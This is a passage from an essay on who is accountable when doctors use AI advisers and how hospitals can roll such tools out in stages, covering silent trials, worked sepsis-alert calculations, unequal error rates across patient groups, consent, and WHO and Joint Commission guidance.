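In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame an automated system's failure on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, she argues, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

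One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly in a confusing situation, after automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand. She argues that blaming the pilots diverts attention from how the whole system had shaped their skills and choices.

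A doctor using an AI adviser can be in a similar position. She signs the prescription, but she probably did not choose the tool, cannot inspect the model, and may have lost some of the skill she needs to notice its mistakes. The comparison fits an unexplained sepsis score better than a mark on a mammogram, because a radiologist can check the mark herself.

The usual argument for holding doctors liable is that a doctor who answers for the result has a reason to check the advice. If only the maker were liable, she could accept the advice unchecked. Patients also benefit from having one identifiable person who must explain what happened to them, which a software company in another country is unlikely to do.

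The evidence for this reply is weaker than one might expect. Mello and colleagues reviewed research on malpractice law in *JAMA* in 2020, and most of the studies found no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care. The studies were not about AI, but there is little reason to expect a stronger effect when doctors use it. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may open an explanation she would have skipped, but that fear, like a course on bias, can't give her medical knowledge she lacks.

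Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), a founding work in the economics of law, suggests a way between these positions: place the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. A doctor should answer for prescribing penicillin despite an allergy noted at the top of the record, even if software recommended it. A hospital should answer for switching on a sepsis alarm without checking the threshold against its own patients. The maker should answer for a flaw that misleads doctors in 500 clinics, because no single clinic sees enough cases to find it.

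The AMA's October framework would likewise assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. To apply that principle after an accident, a court would need to know which version of the model was running, what it recommended, and whether the doctor opened the recommendation. If the hospital has kept only the doctor's final note, the court may be able to examine only the doctor's decision.

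## The case for staged release and its conditions

Hospitals have plenty of legal freedom to decide when their doctors start using an AI adviser. A hospital can give the tool a little influence over care, measure what happens, and extend that influence only if the results are good. This is a middle course between switching the tool on for everyone and waiting for proof that patients live longer.

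Supporters of staged release agree with supporters of early release that some faults appear only in a working clinic. They also agree with those who would wait that a doctor's right to reject the tool's advice is weak evidence of safety. They would therefore let a few clinicians use a tool before anyone has shown that patients do better with it, but only after it has passed cheaper and safer tests.

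In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals make too little use of silent trials. They introduce CANAIRI, an international group developing guidance on how to run them. *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), known as DECIDE-AI, covers the next step, in which clinicians first use a tool on real patients. Vasey and colleagues want these studies to start small, because few tools with promising laboratory results have been shown to benefit patients. The guideline lists 17 AI-specific items that researchers should report, but it sets no pass mark. Melissa McCradden worked on both papers, and Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers behind the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, helped to write DECIDE-AI.

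### Five stages and their stopping rules

| Stage | Question | What to measure | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the hospital's own past records | Does the tool work for patients like ours? | Missed cases and false alarms, overall and by patient group | Either exceeds a limit set in advance |
| Silent trial | Does it work on live data, and early enough to help? | The same, plus missing data, delays and the timing of advice | Results are much worse than on past records, or most advice comes too late |
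| Small supervised release | What do clinicians do with the advice? | How often they follow right and wrong advice, time spent, extra tests | New errors outweigh corrected ones, or the advice contributes to a serious injury |
| Randomised or stepped rollout | Do patients do better than without it? | Outcomes with and without the tool | Patients do worse with it, or gain too little to justify the cost |
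| Continued monitoring | Does it still work? | Missing data, number of alerts, accuracy in a regular sample | Any of these leaves its agreed range |

No regulator prescribes exactly this sequence. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart drugs, proposes six similar stages, with an extra test on records from other places and periods.

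Whoever runs the stages should write down the limits before seeing any results, because a hospital that has already paid for a tool can easily persuade itself that a disappointing figure is good enough. The hospital should also decide who can switch the tool off, preferably someone who didn't choose it.

### What silent trials have caught

A silent trial at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children exposed a fault that had made a model useless. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which was trained on ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which would need surgery for a blockage. Its area under the curve was 0.90 on images set aside from the original data, but only 0.50, no better than chance, when it ran silently on 523 kidneys from new patients from August to December 2020. At the chosen threshold, the model classified every kidney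 as blocked.

The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age hardly helped. The main cause was the file format, because the model had been trained on JPEGs and the new images were PNGs. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs, the area under the curve rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model with the new cases included, and it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial of 711 kidneys.

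Doctors would soon have noticed a tool that predicted surgery for every infant, but a smaller drop in accuracy, like the one a silent trial found in 2025, is harder to notice. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that used the LLM GPT-4.1-mini to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. On 263 older notes, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and equals 1 for a perfect tool, was 0.92 for current side effects. In a silent run on 884 new notes between May and July 2025, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The two tests scored somewhat different judgements, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But a hospital that had relied on the older notes would probably have expected far fewer mistakes than its staff would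 have met.

Gallifant's group also ran a randomised experiment in which 17 research staff reviewed 20 notes, some with the system's help and some without. With help, the median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four, and staff got all the labels right somewhat more often (odds ratio 1.45, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.08), but they did not grade severity measurably better. They also agreed with one another much more. People who copy the same AI answer will agree whether or not it is right, so a hospital shouldn't treat agreement among users as evidence of accuracy.

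Silent trials are still rare. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries, while the FDA has authorised hundreds of AI devices for the US market alone.

### A sepsis alert from first test to routine use

Suppose a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, 3% of which involve sepsis, is considering a sepsis alert. It decides in advance that the alert must flag at least 60% of patients who develop sepsis and raise no more than five false alerts for every true one. (The numbers are invented, but they resemble results for Epic's second sepsis model.)

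The hospital first runs the tool on 10,000 past admissions, 300 of them with sepsis. At the vendor's suggested threshold, the tool flags 165 of the 300 (55%) and fails. At a lower threshold, it flags 210 (70%), raises 945 false alerts (4.5 for every true one), and passes.

The hospital should count a sepsis patient as missed whenever the tool didn't flag them, even if it couldn't score them. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if a patient's blood count wasn't yet available, which left 10% to 30% of sepsis cases out of their analysis, depending on the health system. Counting those patients as missed would lower a sensitivity of 60% to between 42% and 54%.

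The silent trial lasts three months and covers 5,000 admissions, 150 of them with sepsis. The tool flags 96 of the 150 (64%) and raises 480 false alerts, which is within both limits. But an alert is of little use if the doctor already suspects sepsis. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends counting how many true alerts come before clinicians recognise the problem. The hospital can treat the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. In this example, 60 of the 96 true alerts come after such an order, so only 36 could help.

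This count is more reliable in a silent trial than after release. In Wong's study, the model's warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors' first such order. But doctors could see the alerts, which may have prompted some of those orders.

Next, the hospital shows the alerts to doctors on a few wards. These doctors start treatment after 60% of the useful alerts (u in the break-even condition) and give unnecessary antibiotics after 5% of the false ones (v). If all the hospital's doctors responded this way, for every 5,000 admissions about 22 patients would get treatment sooner and 24 would get antibiotics they didn't need. The hospital has decided that a needless course of antibiotics is one-fifth as bad as late treatment of sepsis (k = 0.2), so the 24 needless courses count as about 5 late treatments, far fewer than the 22 prevented.

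The hospital can use the same calculation to set a stopping rule. The harm would equal the benefit if doctors gave antibiotics after about 22% of the false alerts. If doctors also recognised sepsis late in four patients because there was no alert, the break-even rate would fall to about 18%. The hospital could reasonably stop at 15% to leave a margin for error.

A small release can test this limit but can't prove a benefit, because doctors will see only seven or eight useful alerts for every 100 false ones. If they give antibiotics after five of 100 false alerts, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%, safely below 15%. But if they act on five of eight useful alerts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

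In the stepped rollout that follows, the hospital turns the alert on in one group of wards after another, in random order, and compares wards that have it with those still waiting. Deaths are the most important outcome, but a single hospital can rarely detect a difference in them. Detecting a fall in sepsis mortality from 10% to 8% would take about 6,400 patients with sepsis, even before adjusting for patients sharing a ward. This hospital sees 600 a year, so it would need more than ten years.

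It could join with other hospitals or choose an outcome that needs fewer patients. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients, in which a sepsis warning also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, up from 22.5. The increase in days alive and out of hospital is much better evidence of benefit than faster treatment. In a Thai trial in the same review, an alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell by only four minutes.

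After the rollout, the hospital has to watch for a decline in the AI's performance. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in use at one large health care organisation. Their predicted risks often matched actual risks less closely before the systems became noticeably worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Missing or late data gave an even earlier warning, because staff could see it without waiting to learn what happened to patients. Suppose 2% of the hospital's sepsis scores normally lack a recent blood count, and the share jumps to 10% after the laboratory changes its software. The hospital could hide the sepsis alerts from doctors until it has fixed the problem.

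*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* found that experts widely recommend monitoring but rarely specify what results should trigger action, so the hospital will have to choose those limits itself.

### Which uses suit early advice

Early advice is safest when the clinician can check it, has time to do so, can reverse a mistake, and knows enough to recognise one. The alert about metronidazole in Nairobi met all four conditions. The stool result was in the record, the child was not in immediate danger, and the clinician regularly treated diarrhoea. If the child had not improved without the drug, they could have come back for it.

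Warnings about a recorded allergy and reminders of an overdue test also suit early use. A suggested dose for an unfamiliar drug is riskier, because the clinician can't tell from her own knowledge whether it is wrong. She should check the dose in a reliable reference before prescribing. Early on, an AI's estimate that a patient has too little chance of survival to justify ECMO should not influence treatment, because even a specialist can't check the estimate at the bedside and withholding ECMO may be fatal.

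Advice to add a test or treatment is usually easier to reverse than advice to omit one. If a tool wrongly suggests a blood test, the patient has an unnecessary blood draw. If it wrongly suggests that chest pain needs no test, the patient goes home, and the doctor may not get another chance to find the cause. Biopsies and operations are exceptions.

Urgent alerts leave doctors little time to check them, yet some may do the most good, as the Taiwanese electrocardiogram warnings appear to have done. A tool that fails one of the four conditions may still be worth using, but the hospital should have stronger evidence of its accuracy before doctors see its advice.

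### Clinics with few experts

Clinics with few experts have the most to gain from an adviser but are the least able to check it. Even so, the break-even condition shows that they don't always need to wait longest.

Suppose a tool is correct for 75% of patients and a clinician is correct for 60%. She cannot tell the tool's good advice from its bad, so when they disagree, she follows it half the time, effectively at random. Her accuracy still rises to 67.5%, because the tool is more accurate than she is. The accuracy of a specialist who is correct for 80% of patients and uses the tool in the same way falls to 77.5%.

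For such clinics, the important comparison is between the accuracy of the tool alone and that of the clinicians alone, with extra weight for dangerous mistakes. This comparison has to be made with local patients. AuntMinnie's *WHO: AI use in low-income countries could be ‘dangerous’* reports a World Health Organization (WHO) warning that a model might recommend an approach appropriate only in a rich country. A tool that did well in Boston could recommend that a rural clinician order a scan that no hospital within a day's travel can provide.

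Penda shows that low-cost clinics can run most of the stages. It compared clinicians with and without AI Consult and quickly reviewed any case in which a patient suffered an adverse event, according to Korom and colleagues. Staff who watched clinicians at work also found that slow computers were delaying the advice.

Penda also had 15 clinics and a technology company's support, which a single rural clinic does not have. A health ministry or teaching hospital could run the first two stages for a group of similar clinics, and a doctor elsewhere could review a sample of the advice every week. Until the results are available, the tool could be limited to advice that clinicians can check against the record or a national guideline.

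### Consent and disclosure

Silent trials and tests on past records don't change anyone's care, so ethics committees often allow them without patients' consent. The silent trial of Epic's second model at three Boston-area hospitals, described in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, was exempt from ethics review.

Silent trials still raise an ethical problem because they may withhold information that doctors could have acted on, as the review *Transforming sepsis management* points out. This happened during Penda's rollout, when a patient died after the tool had raised several red alerts that clinicians could not see. A silent trial should therefore end once it has enough cases to show whether the alerts are reliable.

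Once clinicians see the advice, a hospital has to decide whether it is doing research. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A randomised rollout whose results the hospital plans to publish will usually count as research and need ethical review. The review committee can waive individual consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without a waiver, and certain other conditions are met. If the hospital shows the tool to two wards only to improve its own service, it may call this quality improvement and avoid the review. But patients face the same risk under either label, so the hospital should seek an independent review whenever wrong advice could cause serious harm. It should also ask patients who are able to decide for their consent if the tool might lead doctors to depart from standard care.

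Kwong and colleagues surveyed families and found that they knew little about how the kidney model would be used in their child's care. Patients should know what the software advises on, how well it has done at this hospital so far, who makes the decision, whom to ask about the software, and whether they can refuse its use. A confused patient with a high fever can't take this in, so the hospital needs to inform people on admission where it can. It also needs to tell them afterwards if the advice contributed to harm. Disclosure doesn't make the advice safer, because patients are even less able to check it than doctors.

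### Unequal error rates

A tool can be accurate on average and still fail one group of patients. In the silent test of Epic's second model, the default threshold produced these results:

| Age | Patients with sepsis | Share flagged in advance | False alarms among patients without sepsis | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 0.8% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 8.9% | 0.86 |
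| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 32.2% | 0.75 |

The model missed nearly two-thirds of the youngest patients with sepsis. The oldest group accounted for about a quarter of hospital stays but 60% of the false alarms. A hospital that looked only at the area under the curve would have concluded that the model worked best for the young. The area under the curve measures how well the model ranks patients within an age group, but young patients had lower scores overall, so few of them reached the alert threshold. Wong's group compared the area under the curve and typical scores across groups, but those comparisons would not directly show how many patients the alert missed in each group.

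Hospitals should therefore compare missed cases and false alarms at the threshold they intend to use. This hospital had so few false alarms among young patients that it could try a lower threshold for them.

Small groups make the check difficult. The final kidney model found every blockage in girls, but only six of the 75 blocked kidneys in the second silent trial belonged to girls. A model that finds 61% of blockages would still find all six about one time in twenty. Hospitals can pool their results or run the silent trial for longer to get enough cases.

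The definition of the disease can also hide unequal treatment. The Boston study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a culture. If doctors are less likely to suspect sepsis in some groups, the patients they overlook will not be counted as missed cases. An expert review of a random sample of records, including those of patients neither the doctor nor the tool flagged, would find some of these missed cases.

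### Guidance from the WHO and the Joint Commission

The WHO's guidance of 18 January 2024 covers large multimodal models, which can take in text, images and other data. It gives governments the main responsibility for setting standards, according to Baker McKenzie's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance* (2024). UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* adds that governments should invest in computing power and public data sets for developers who agree to follow ethical principles. The WHO also wants regulators to assess and approve these models where resources permit, and independent auditors to examine widely used ones after release.

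In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published non-binding guidance for hospitals and other care providers. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, lists the guidance's subjects, which include privacy, the reporting of safety events and the assessment of bias. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the guidance also calls for policies on local validation and monitoring, which correspond to the first two stages and the last.

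In June 2026 CHAI published more detailed playbooks and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the certification assesses how a hospital governs AI, not individual products. A certified hospital could still use a poor sepsis alert, though it should be more likely to discover the problem.

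The WHO's approach could protect patients in clinics too small to have an AI committee, but only where the government has a capable regulator. The American approach relies on people who know the hospital, but hospitals can ignore the guidance. CHAI's nearly 3,000 member organisations include industry leaders and start-ups, so some of those behind the guidance may have products to sell. Neither the WHO's guidance nor the 2025 American guidance sets a number of missed cases or false alerts at which a hospital should switch a tool off.

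### Whether small hospitals can afford it

Critics can fairly object that only large teaching hospitals have the staff for all this, though shared software removes some of the work. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a free platform, installed at six Canadian sites, that runs imaging models within a hospital and records doctors' feedback. One heart-imaging model on the platform has already moved from a silent trial to monitored use. STEP, the software built by Campanella and colleagues, runs silent trials of tools that read pathology slides. The three institutions that have used it are all large academic centres. Each new site still has to connect the software to its own systems, and nobody has measured how much work that takes.

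Expert time costs more than computing. Gallifant's system cost about two US cents per note, so running it on all 884 notes in the silent trial would cost less than $20. Research staff needed seven minutes per note without AI, so they would take more than 100 hours to check them all.

A small hospital may also see too few cases to estimate sensitivity quickly. With 2,000 admissions a year, 60 of them with sepsis, it would need 20 months to see the 100 cases that give a reasonable estimate. A few months would be enough to show whether doctors could tolerate the false alerts, since there would be about 16 a month if the alert behaved as in the earlier example. The hospital could take its estimate of sensitivity from a larger hospital with similar patients, and use its own silent trial to check false alerts, missing data and the threshold. If it can't spare anyone to do even that, it would also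 struggle to notice the tool failing after release, and should wait.

### When the model changes before the stages end

A full set of stages could take two years, and few developers leave a model unchanged for that long. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues called dynamic deployment, in which developers may update a model during a trial under the trial's supervision. The trial tests the tool together with its procedure for updates. This would keep the results relevant for longer, but a good average across versions could hide one bad version. *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released* says the experts behind DECIDE-AI were divided over changing a tool during a study, because it can make the results hard to interpret.

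The early stages are quick to repeat. Suppose a hospital has kept 1,000 cases from its silent trial and runs a new version of the tool on them. If the two versions disagree on 60 cases, experts need to review only those, without knowing which version gave which answer. If the new version is right in 45 and the old one in 15, accuracy has risen by three percentage points. A few weeks of silent running would then show whether the new version also works on live data, where something as simple as a file format can make it fail.

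The hospital should still look closely at the 15 new mistakes, because doctors have had no practice spotting them. After a major change, it should also remeasure how often doctors follow wrong advice, since a better model may make them less careful.

All this depends on knowing when the model has changed. The contract should require the supplier to give the hospital notice of any change and let it keep the current version until it has tested the new one. If the supplier refuses, the hospital shouldn't use the tool for advice on diagnosis or treatment.
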